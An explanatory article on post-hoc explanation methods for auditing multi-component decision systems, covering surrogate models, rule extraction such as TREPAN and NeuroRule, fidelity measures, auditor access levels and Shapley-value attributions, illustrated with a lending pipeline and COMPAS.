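# Post-hoc explanation methods for auditing decision systems built from several learned components

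## What is a mixed decision system, and what does an auditor want to know about it?

Post-hoc explanation methods describe how an automated system reaches its outputs. An analyst applies them after training, without changing the system. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had an explanation component, but explanation became an organised research field only with a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). Many of the methods suit a single model, such as a network that labels images or a formula that predicts who will repay a debt.

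Modern AI systems usually embed several models in a longer chain of data collection, infrastructure and later decisions, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues also include the parts that nobody trained, such as business rules, blacklists, whitelists and the logic that links a prediction to an action.

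A decision system consists of all the models, rules and thresholds that turn a case's data into a decision, and the links between them. A component is any part with its own input and output, and components form a pipeline when the output of one is an input to another. A system is mixed when its components are of different kinds. An auditor is anyone who has to check the system, such as the owner's staff, a regulator or an outside researcher.

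### A loan application and the parts that decide it

For example, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, simulated a lending pipeline using a public data set on home-equity credit lines. They divided its 22 features, the recorded facts about each applicant, among three hypothetical firms. One firm computes a fraud score from features such as the age of the applicant's oldest account. Another computes a credit score from features such as the months since the applicant last fell behind on a payment. The third, a bank, feeds both scores into its own model, along with features such as how much of the available credit the applicant has used, to classify applicants as good or bad risks. The bank's model is mediocre, ranking a random good risk above a random bad one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

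The simulated pipeline stops at the bank's prediction. A working lender needs at least a threshold that turns the prediction into a yes or no, and probably some business rules. Suppose the bank also declines every applicant whose fraud score exceeds a fixed limit, whatever its own model predicts.

The fraud model and the bank's model are both tree ensembles. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (is the oldest account less than two years old?) that ends in a number. An ensemble combines the numbers from many trees, often hundreds. In a boosted ensemble, the training procedure fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read one small tree but can't take in five hundred at once. The output also moves in jumps, because it changes only when an input crosses a threshold in one of the questions.

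The credit model is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes the result through a fixed curve. Training sets the weights, and the numbers the units produce for a particular case are called activations. A single weight usually doesn't stand for anything a loan officer would recognise. The override is a rule that a person wrote, and it takes a few seconds to read. Once the fraud score passes the limit, the override determines the decision regardless of the rest of the application.

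Lenders could also use other kinds of component. A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary as it goes, which suits three years of monthly account movements. A policy chooses an action in each situation and is usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A collections department might use a policy to decide whether to call a late payer, write to them or wait, and its choice today changes the data it receives next month. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It might summarise an applicant's letters for the other models or draft the refusal.

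### Four questions

An auditor of such a system wants to know what it computes, which inputs a given decision depended on, which component produced that decision, and where the system is wrong.

To know what the system computes, an auditor needs to know how it behaves over all cases, including which factors it leaves out. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing.

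A declined applicant asks a narrower question, which is what inputs counted against them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), all model-risk staff at the bank Wells Fargo, observe in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that the answer is straightforward when a model is additive but not when inputs interact. Suppose heavy debt lowers a score by 2 points, a recent missed payment lowers it by 1, and the two together lower it by a further 3. An applicant with both loses 6 points, but the last 3 belong to neither input alone, so any method that lists reasons needs a convention for dividing them. The pipeline adds another difficulty, because "your fraud score" is a correct answer at the level of the bank's model but of little use to someone who cannot see what went into that score.

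An auditor needs a standard from outside the system to find where it is wrong. ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and the developer answered that the scores met a different test of fairness, calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has set the criterion. The error may also lie in the input data rather than in a model. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one mistake.

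An auditor of a mixed system wants to know which component decided, a question that hardly arises with a single model. Suppose a bank's rule rejects an applicant because her fraud score is just over the limit. The bank's tree model may have rated her a good risk, in which case even a perfect explanation of that model would not explain her rejection. Knowing which component decided also shows who has to act. If the rule decided, the bank can move the limit or the fraud-scoring firm can correct its data, but retraining the bank's model would not change her outcome.

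### What the auditor can reach, and what it costs

An auditor's access largely determines how many of these questions they can answer. With query access, often called black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read a model's weights and activations. Writers use "grey-box" for access between these two, but they define it differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a partial view of a model's internals, such as some activations or output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to a firm that runs another company's model and has the logs, prompts and configuration but not the weights. Casper and colleagues also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data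 and similar material. This can be the most valuable kind in a mixed system, because a diagram of the loan pipeline and the text of the override rule would answer some questions that the credit network's weights could not.

Access also varies by component. The bank can inspect its own tree model, but it sees only one number per applicant from each purchased score. Its contracts determine whether it may send invented applicants to the scoring firms. Regulators' access is less clear. Vadlamani and colleagues list regulators as usually having grey-box or white-box access, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical case of someone who sees only inputs and outputs and needs the model holder's cooperation to see more.

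*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least query access. Querying yields evidence about the actual system, works whatever is inside it, and can be repeated at will. Casper and colleagues object that it hides how the system is divided into parts. With queries alone, an auditor cannot study a filter, such as the bank's override, separately from the model behind it.

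Query access is the easiest kind for the audited party to grant, but it still reveals information about the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews a decade of work on copying models through their public interfaces. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services returned enough information, such as confidence values, for an outsider to reconstruct linear models and decision trees from queries alone. Later attacks try to recover a functionally identical copy of a tree ensemble using counterfactual explanations, which state a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Even a single explanation can reveal confidential information. In an example from Martens and colleagues, telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have meant approval discloses the bank's threshold.

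White-box access brings more risks and burdens for the company being audited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and theft of the weights among the risks, and staff time and delayed releases among the burdens. The paper is about the largest AI developers, but a firm whose business is selling a score has the same reasons to worry, since the formula is its product. Charnock and colleagues think that known safeguards can probably contain the risks. Casper and colleagues describe several: an interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the company's own servers, a secure room on its premises, and confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors. The legal and physical measures have long track records in other industries, but the technical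 ones are newer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a trial of secure enclaves (protected hardware that lets each side keep its material from the other) with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had covered only small systems outside production.

### Explaining a model, or using one that needs no explaining

A post-hoc explanation comes from a procedure separate from the model it explains. It may be a surrogate model (a simpler model that the auditor fits to the system's outputs), a set of extracted if-then rules, or a feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to one output. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones.

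Rudin's central argument concerns fidelity, or how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model and make it unnecessary, so every explanation of an unreadable model is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a person who receives it cannot tell which group their case is in. Rudin also denies that unreadable models are much more accurate, at least on structured data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list's error rates there are similar to those of COMPAS.

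The argument about fidelity is strongest against a surrogate meant to stand in for a whole model, and weaker against a partial statement. "The bank declined you because your fraud score exceeded the limit" can be exactly true of one case while leaving out nearly everything about the system. An auditor can also measure fidelity on stated inputs and report it, which is more informative than saying only that explanations are wrong somewhere. The point about accuracy is empirical, and *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) still describes the field as divided over it, although the paper favours readable designs.

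Chen and colleagues raise a more practical objection for mixed systems. They accept that readable models may be the better choice where the stakes are high, but say they are "not feasible" for chains of proprietary models, such as credit scores, held by different firms. The bank could replace its own tree ensemble with a points table, but the two purchased scores in the table would be as opaque as before. Rudin distinguishes models that are black boxes because they are too complicated from those whose owners keep them secret. She believes COMPAS is purely the second kind and would be readable if published. The obstacle in a chain like the bank's is therefore ownership, and a law could change that. Rudin proposes one that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed, and she names credit scoring as a possible case. Her argument is sound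 for a legislator or a bank that has yet to build its system, but an auditor usually arrives after the models are trained and the contracts signed, and has to work with the existing system.

### True of the explanation, of the system, of the world

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS also illustrates a confusion common in this subject, between a surrogate model and the system it approximates. By Rudin's account, the journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The finding was true of their linear model but may not be true of COMPAS, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate can reproduce a system's outputs closely while using different inputs. Rudin shows only that the surrogate could not establish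 that COMPAS used race, so COMPAS may still have used it.

A claim can also describe the system correctly but be wrong about the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in explanation methods will close this gap. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes of what happened, so a model could be perfectly reliable and its explanation perfectly faithful even if the model reached its predictions in a way unrelated to those causes. Oh and Jin are writing about scientists who hope to learn about nature from trained networks, and they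 allow that an explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided that independent theory or experiment supports them.

The choice comes up even within a single attribution method, which has to handle correlated inputs somehow. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared a version that follows the model alone with one that also follows the correlations in the data. It concluded that the right choice depends on the application, because different versions did better in its two real examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

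The gap between system and world is less of a problem for an auditor than for a scientist, because three of the four audit questions are about the system: what it computes, which inputs mattered and which component decided. A faithful explanation can in principle answer these. The fourth question, where the system is wrong, requires a record of who repaid. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The bank can verify this by rerunning the application with the lower figure, but it cannot find out by querying the system whether she would then be more likely to repay.

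## What can a simpler model or a set of rules show about the system it copies?

Fitting a surrogate model requires only the ability to query the system, so the same procedure works on a single neural network and on a whole loan pipeline with its thresholds and overrides. The difficulty is in drawing conclusions about the original system from the surrogate, as with ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS.

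### Fitting a copy and checking it

The procedure has four steps.

1. The auditor chooses a set of inputs, such as past loan applications, invented ones or a mixture.
2. The auditor sends each input to the system and records the output. Whether the applicant later repaid plays no part.
3. The auditor fits a readable model to these pairs of inputs and outputs. It may be a linear formula, a small decision tree, a list of rules or even a short program written by a language model.
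4. The auditor measures fidelity on fresh inputs, because a large enough tree can simply memorise the old ones.

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, call this procedure oracle coaching, where the oracle is the original model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* expresses the third step as a trade-off. The auditor looks for the copy g that minimises L(g, f) + λR(g), where f is the system, L measures the mismatch between g and f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much mismatch the auditor will accept for a simpler copy.

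For a system that outputs a category, such as approve or decline, fidelity is usually the agreement rate on N fresh inputs:

agreement = (number of inputs for which g(x) = f(x)) / N

For a system that outputs a number, such as a credit score, a common measure is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − m)²

Here m is the system's average output. An R² of 1 means the copy is perfect, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average score. Most statistical work uses R² to compare a model with real outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues also use it this way, and measure how well the copy matches the original by the typical size of the difference between them. To interpret a high R² in an audit, a reader therefore needs to know whether the auditor compared a copy with the original system or a model with real outcomes.

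The agreement rate alone does not show whether a copy does better than a trivial one. If a bank approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with 95% of its decisions but contains no information about who gets declined. An agreement rate means little unless the auditor also reports the highest rate that a copy could reach by always giving the same answer.

When the system is a pipeline, the choice of inputs also affects how complicated the simpler model has to be. In the loan example, the auditor could fit a tree to the 22 recorded features of each applicant, or to what the bank's model receives, which includes the two purchased scores. With the scores as inputs, the tree can represent the override with a single split on whether the fraud score is over the limit. With only the recorded features, the tree has to approximate the whole fraud model before it can approximate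 the override, and the auditor would see many splits on account ages in place of a rule that is one line of code in the system.

### Copying the system around one case

A global surrogate copies the system over its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate copies it only near one case, where a very simple model may be enough. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016. It makes many altered versions zᵢ of the case, queries the system f on each, and gives each a weight w(zᵢ) that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits a linear formula g by minimizing the weighted error, Σ w(zᵢ)(f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))², plus a penalty for using many features. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

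A simpler model's explanation depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the system it copies. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) points out that LIME is often unstable, since a small change in the sampling can produce a different explanation of the same input. The width of the neighbourhood also matters, and its effect is easy to calculate for a system with a hard threshold. Suppose a bank declines everyone with a fraud score over 80 and approves everyone else, and an applicant scores exactly 80. An auditor spreads altered versions evenly within 10 points of her score, weights them equally, and fits a straight line to the decisions, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The slope is 0.075 per point. If the auditor widens the neighbourhood to 20 points on either side, the slope halves to 0.0375. Neither slope is part of the bank's rule, which is the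 same in both cases.

A local decision tree would do better here, because it could reproduce the limit with one split. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses both local and global surrogate trees. It translates every path through the tree into linear constraints, which lets a user ask about a case that is only partly described. For example, an auditor could fix an applicant's debts and fraud score and ask which values of the other features still lead to a refusal. The answers are exact for the tree. Whether they also hold for the original model depends on the tree's fidelity, which State and colleagues take as given.

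### Coverage, precision and where rules come from

Each path from the top of a decision tree to one of its ends, or leaves, is an if-then rule, so surrogate trees and rule extraction overlap heavily. Coverage and precision describe how well a single rule fits a system. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those inputs for which the system gives the rule's stated output.

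Suppose 400 of 10,000 applicants have a fraud score over 80 and the bank declines all of them. The rule "decline if the fraud score is over 80" has a coverage of 4% and a precision of 100%. Another 1,500 applicants missed a payment in the last six months, and the bank declines 1,200 of them. The rule "decline if there is a recent missed payment" has a coverage of 15% and a precision of 80%. The second rule applies to more people, but other inputs can outweigh a missed payment, whereas a high fraud score seems to override them. The auditor can test this by generating 1,000 applications with fraud scores over 80 and random values for everything else. If the bank declines all 1,000, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up at most about 0.3% of such applications.

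Every input to a tree ends at exactly one leaf, so the tree's overall agreement rate is the sum of coverage times precision over all its leaves. State and colleagues call a leaf's precision its fidelity, meaning the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output there.

Some methods extract rules from the model's internal structure. This is easiest for tree ensembles, because every path in every tree is already a rule and the main task is to choose among thousands of them. inTrees collects the paths of a random forest, an ensemble whose trees each learn from a different random part of the data. It deletes conditions that make no difference, then builds an ordered list by repeatedly picking the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties in favour of higher coverage and fewer conditions. For a new case, the first rule that applies determines the output. Mairhöfer and colleagues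 note that inTrees calculates each rule's prediction and error from the real outcomes in the data. The procedure therefore does not guarantee that the finished list reproduces the forest's predictions, even though every rule in it came from the forest.

Neural networks do not contain explicit rules. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik describe earlier methods that assumed each internal unit was roughly an on-off switch and searched for the input combinations that turned it on. In their experience, these methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

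An auditor with full access to a tree ensemble can copy it exactly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts any random forest or boosted ensemble into a "born-again" tree, the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Rudin's objection that every explanation of an unreadable model is wrong somewhere does not apply to this tree, although it may still be too large to read. Even checking whether a tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. The survey suggests requiring an exact match only in regions that contain plausible inputs. A related method shrinks an ensemble by repeatedly searching for an input on which the smaller and original versions disagree, and stops when none exists. An auditor could use the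 same kind of search to find a case where a surrogate fails, without waiting for one to turn up in a sample.

The remaining methods need only query access. In a chain like the loan pipeline, they are the only option for the two purchased scores. The bank's own auditor could use any of the methods on the bank's tree ensemble.

### TREPAN, a worked example

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, is still a standard example of extraction by queries. It takes a trained network and its training data and grows a decision tree that imitates the network. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data at the lower levels of the tree, because each split divides the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and using the network to label them.

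1. It replaces the labels in the training data with the network's own outputs.
2. It starts with a tree that is a single leaf and puts that leaf in a queue.
3. It takes the most promising leaf from the queue. The priority of a leaf is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and network agree.
4. It gathers at least 1,000 examples for that leaf. If the training data supply too few, it generates more, drawing each feature at random from the values seen in the data, subject to all the conditions on the path to the leaf.
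5. It looks for the question that best separates the network's outputs. It begins with the best single condition and then tries adding others, to form questions of the type "are at least m of these n conditions true?"
6. It turns the leaf into a branching point and creates the new leaves below it. For each new leaf it queries the network until it is confident either that nearly all inputs there get the same output, in which case the leaf is finished, or that they do not, in which case the leaf joins the queue.
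7. It stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

A question of the type in step 5 might be whether at least two of the following are true: the applicant missed a payment this year, uses more than 80% of the available credit, and has no account older than two years. An ordinary tree needs several questions to express the same condition.

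The priority in step 3 is a leaf's coverage multiplied by its error rate, which is the leaf's contribution to the total disagreement between the tree and the network. TREPAN therefore always expands the leaf that contributes most to that disagreement.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on small networks, each with a single internal layer of at most 40 units. The networks had learned four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence (promoters and protein-coding regions), and identifying the party of US members of Congress by their votes. They compared the results with those of C4.5, a standard program that builds a decision tree directly from the data.

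| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small, averaging between 9 and 12 questions, while C4.5 used 155 on the protein-coding task.

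The promoter row shows why accuracy cannot be used to measure fidelity. The tree classified the DNA correctly more often than it agreed with the network. With only two possible labels, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in about 6% of cases, and the reverse in about 9%. The 6% would please someone who wanted a good promoter detector, but they would mislead an auditor of the network because the tree's correct answers hide the network's mistakes.

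### How 97% fidelity can hide a fault

A surrogate's average agreement with the system does not show where the two disagree. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 300 moved to the country within the past year. A fault in the data feed records their missing credit histories as defaults, so the system declines all 300. An auditor unaware of the fault fits a surrogate tree. One of its leaves covers 7,500 applicants with moderate debts and no missed payments, including the 300. The leaf predicts approval for all of them, but the system approves only the other 7,200. Every other leaf matches the system perfectly, so the tree agrees with the system on 97% of applicants overall and on none of the 300 recent arrivals.

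The tree agrees with the system on 9,700 of 10,000 applicants, a fidelity of 97%, but its fidelity for the new arrivals is zero. The tree doesn't test when an applicant arrived, so a reader would conclude that arrival date makes no difference. That conclusion is wrong for the new arrivals, who are the people the fault harms. Checking each leaf separately would hardly help, because the leaf they fall into has a precision of 96%.

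A method like TREPAN could easily produce this tree. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik had it stop splitting a leaf once they could be confident that at least 95% of the inputs there received the same output. A leaf with 4% exceptions meets that standard. Even if the new arrivals had their own leaf, its priority would be 0.03 × 1 = 0.03. A leaf with 40% of the applicants and a fidelity of 90% would be split first, because its priority would be 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. Under a tight size limit, the algorithm therefore uses its queries on common cases.

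The auditor can still find the fault from the same data by examining the disagreements. About 30 of 1,000 fresh applications would produce disagreements, all from new arrivals. If the 300 errors were scattered at random, fidelity would also be 97%, but the disagreements would have no pattern. Measuring fidelity by group also reveals the fault if the auditor already suspects a particular group. Both checks fail if the auditor's inputs include no new arrivals, or if the data contain no field that identifies them.

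### Shorter rules

A surrogate is useful only if a person can read it, but limiting its length usually makes it match the original system less closely. Kodavanti and colleagues measured the effect of such a limit with NeuroRule, which extracts rules from a neural network by simulated evolution. It starts with 100 rule sets and, over 200 generations, recombines them, makes random changes, and favours those that agree most often with the network. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions, and keeps a range of rule sets that no other beats on both agreement and number of conditions.

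The researchers tried both versions on networks trained to predict breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes from medical records. The pressure for brevity cut the average size of the rule sets from between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the task and the amount of training data, to between 1.5 and 14. Accuracy barely changed. In one heart disease experiment, the average fell from 132 conditions to 7, and accuracy from 90.0% to 89.3%. The number of conditions is only a rough guide to readability, because a NeuroRule condition may compare one feature with another and raise either to a power.

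These accuracies measure how often the rules give the correct diagnosis, but an auditor wants to know how often they match the network, which is their fidelity. The two measures are equal in one experiment by Kodavanti and colleagues, who trained a breast cancer network on the middle 80% of the data, leaving out patients with extreme measurements. The network made no errors on test patients from the same range, so the rules' accuracy on those patients is also their fidelity. It was 94.7% for both the long rule sets, which averaged 39 conditions, and the short ones, which averaged 1.5. Both figures are probably too high, since the researchers picked the most accurate rule set from each run, but the extra conditions did not improve fidelity in this experiment.

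The same experiment had a very different result for patients with extreme measurements, with the network right 75.9% of the time and the short rules 92.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues count this as a success and suggest that short rules capture general principles and ignore noise. The rules do predict cancer better for these patients, but they are a poor copy of the network, because two models whose accuracies differ by 16.6 percentage points must disagree on at least 16.6% of cases. An auditor who relied on the rules would miss most of the network's main problem, its poor accuracy on unusual patients.

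Kodavanti and colleagues also tested NeuroRule without the original data, by drawing each feature at random from its full range and having the network label the results. The rules became less accurate on real patients, falling from 89.9% to 82.4% in one breast cancer experiment. The researchers' explanation is that the network behaves erratically where it had little training data, and the rules use their few conditions to imitate it there. A short copy cannot match the system everywhere, so the inputs used to build it determine where it does. A bank's auditor would naturally use real applications to learn how the system treats typical customers and invented ones to find out how it handles strange cases, but a single small tree is unlikely to serve both purposes.

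### The same answers from different variables

A rule set with one or two conditions matched the breast cancer network's output on almost 95% of ordinary patients, although the data contain 30 measurements of each tumour. The network may still use the other 28 or so. Many of the measurements rise and fall together, so a rule about one can give the same answers as a network that uses another. Rules can therefore match a system's outputs without using the same variables, and Mairhöfer and colleagues tested the two kinds of match separately.

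Researchers compared 12 surrogate and rule-extraction methods on random forests of 500 trees. They used 11 simulations, in which they knew which variables affected the outcome, and 67 real data sets. For each simpler model or rule set, they measured how much its predictions differed from the forest's on test data, how much the variables it used differed from those in the forest's individual trees, and how many splits, conditions or coefficients it contained.

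No method was best on every measure. SLIM, which builds a shallow tree and fits a separate linear formula in each leaf, matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 real data sets with a numerical outcome. On the 39 data sets with categorical outcomes, inTrees had the best average rank. ART (artificial representative tree), which builds a new tree to resemble the forest's trees, produced the smallest copies. In the simulations its trees had two to five splits, but for numerical outcomes its predictions were among those that differed more from the forest's.

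The simplest method in the comparison, which picks the tree in the forest most similar to all the others, gave the closest match in variables on the real data. This "most representative tree" is part of the system itself, but a single tree can be a poor guide to what 500 trees decide together. It can also be very large, with up to 671 splits in one simulation.

That simulation is the clearest case of a method matching the forest well in its choice of variables but poorly in its predictions, or the reverse. Only eight of the simulation's 100 variables affected the outcome. The most representative tree reproduced the forest's choice of variables better than any other method, using all eight relevant variables and all 92 irrelevant ones, but it reproduced the forest's predictions worst. Node harvest, which fits a weighted collection of overlapping rules to the forest's outputs, matched the predictions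 best. It typically used seven of the eight relevant variables and none of the irrelevant ones. A linear formula used all eight, along with about 22 irrelevant ones.

The irrelevant variables in the most representative tree may be useful in an audit, although Mairhöfer and colleagues regard them as a defect in an explanation. They are a defect if the aim is to learn what drives the outcome. But the tree was taken unchanged from the forest, so the forest also contains its splits on those variables. If one of them were an applicant's postcode, the auditor would want to know, and node harvest's cleaner and more accurate copy would not show it.

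Mairhöfer and colleagues used default or recommended settings throughout their comparison, and tuning could change the rankings. Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 real data sets with numerical outcomes. The size measure counts SLIM's splits but leaves out the coefficients in its leaves, so SLIM looks simpler than it is. The measure of variable use registers only whether two models use the same variables, even if they use them in opposite directions. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods scored a perfect match on this measure.

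One recommendation for data of unknown structure is to fit several different kinds of copy and compare them. Most of the methods took a few minutes or less in simulations. Suppose one decision tree splits on age, another splits on home ownership, and both agree with a lender's system on 96% of applicants. Neither tree is evidence that the system uses the variable it splits on, because the older applicants in the lender's records may be the ones who own homes. More applications with the same pattern won't show which variable the system uses. To find out, the auditor can submit invented applications from young homeowners and older tenants, or take real applications, change only the age, and see whether any decision changes.

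## What does a feature attribution score mean?

Changing one input and rerunning the system shows what that input does while everything else stays the same, but it does not divide an output among inputs that act together. In the earlier credit example, heavy debt lowered an applicant's score by 2 points, a recent missed payment lowered it by 1, and having both lowered it by a further 3. Removing the debt from her application restores 5 points and removing the missed payment restores 4, so the two tests account for 9 points when she lost only 6. A feature attribution has to give the inputs shares that add up to 6, and the usual method comes from game theory.

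### Shapley's rule for sharing

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S can earn on its own. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the total when they join. The credit depends on the order, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

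Here n is the number of players, R runs over the n! orders, and S_R is the group that joined before player i in order R. In the credit example, the players are the debt and the missed payment. If the debt joins first, it accounts for a loss of 2 points and the missed payment for the other 4. In the opposite order, the missed payment accounts for 1 and the debt for 5. The averages are 3.5 points for the debt and 2.5 for the missed payment, so the rule splits the 3 shared points equally.

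The shares always add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody), a property called efficiency. For a model, the scores add up to the output minus a reference output, in the model's units. Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies efficiency and a few other conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the total.

An exact calculation needs v for every possible group of inputs. The 22 features in the home-equity credit data form about 4.2 million groups, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Linear models and tree ensembles have shortcuts that give exact scores.

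### What "absent" means

Shapley's proof is about games, so it applies to a model only after someone defines the game's value function, v. For a set of inputs S, v(S) should be the model's output when only those inputs are known. The bank's model cannot run on an incomplete application, so every method has to fill in values for the missing inputs.

The simplest choice is to copy the missing values from one reference case. The interventional version repeats this with many reference cases, called the baseline, and averages the outputs:

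v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's own values for the inputs in S, and X_rest for values taken from a random member of the baseline. The observational version instead takes the average output among people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional and observational versions agree when the inputs are statistically independent, but they usually differ otherwise. The interventional version creates impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account, so the scores depend on how the model treats people who cannot exist. The observational version avoids this but is much harder to calculate, because few real people match an applicant on many inputs at once. In the paper with the simulated loan pipeline, Chen and colleagues list seven approaches to estimating the observational version, but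 one agreed approach for the interventional version. They also note that the original SHAP paper set out to calculate observational values but in practice calculated interventional ones. An audit that reports only "SHAP values" therefore doesn't specify which version it used.

### Two inputs that always agree

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a lender's score equals x₁, which is +1 for applicants who live north of a river and −1 for those who live south. Another field, x₂, records ethnicity as +1 or −1. The city is so segregated that x₂ always equals x₁, and half the population has each value, so the average score is 0. One applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and therefore a score of 1.

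In the interventional version, knowing only x₁ gives an output of 1. Knowing only x₂ gives 0, because the calculation fills in x₁ from random people, half of whom live on each side of the river, so x₁ gets all the credit. In the observational version, knowing only x₂ also gives 1, because everyone of that ethnicity lives in the north. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input half.

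The lender could have used ethnicity directly, or averaged the two fields, and every real applicant would have received the same score.

| What the lender's score uses | Interventional credit (x₁, x₂) | Observational credit (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| District only | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Ethnicity only | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Average of the two | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The interventional score shows whether the system reads the ethnicity field. Its zero in the first row is correct, but it does not rule out that the lender treats the two groups differently, because district is a perfect proxy for ethnicity. The observational score shows whether ethnicity helps predict the output in any way, including through proxies. It cannot show which field the lender used, because its values are the same in all three rows.

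In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit. The observational version gave it some, and gave the other inputs less, because body mass index is correlated with them. They suggest using this effect to detect a model that relies on a protected trait through other inputs, though they acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find stand-ins. An auditor who has the ethnicity field can also compare the average scores of the two groups. In the river example, this comparison gives the full gap of 2 points, which neither kind of attribution shows.

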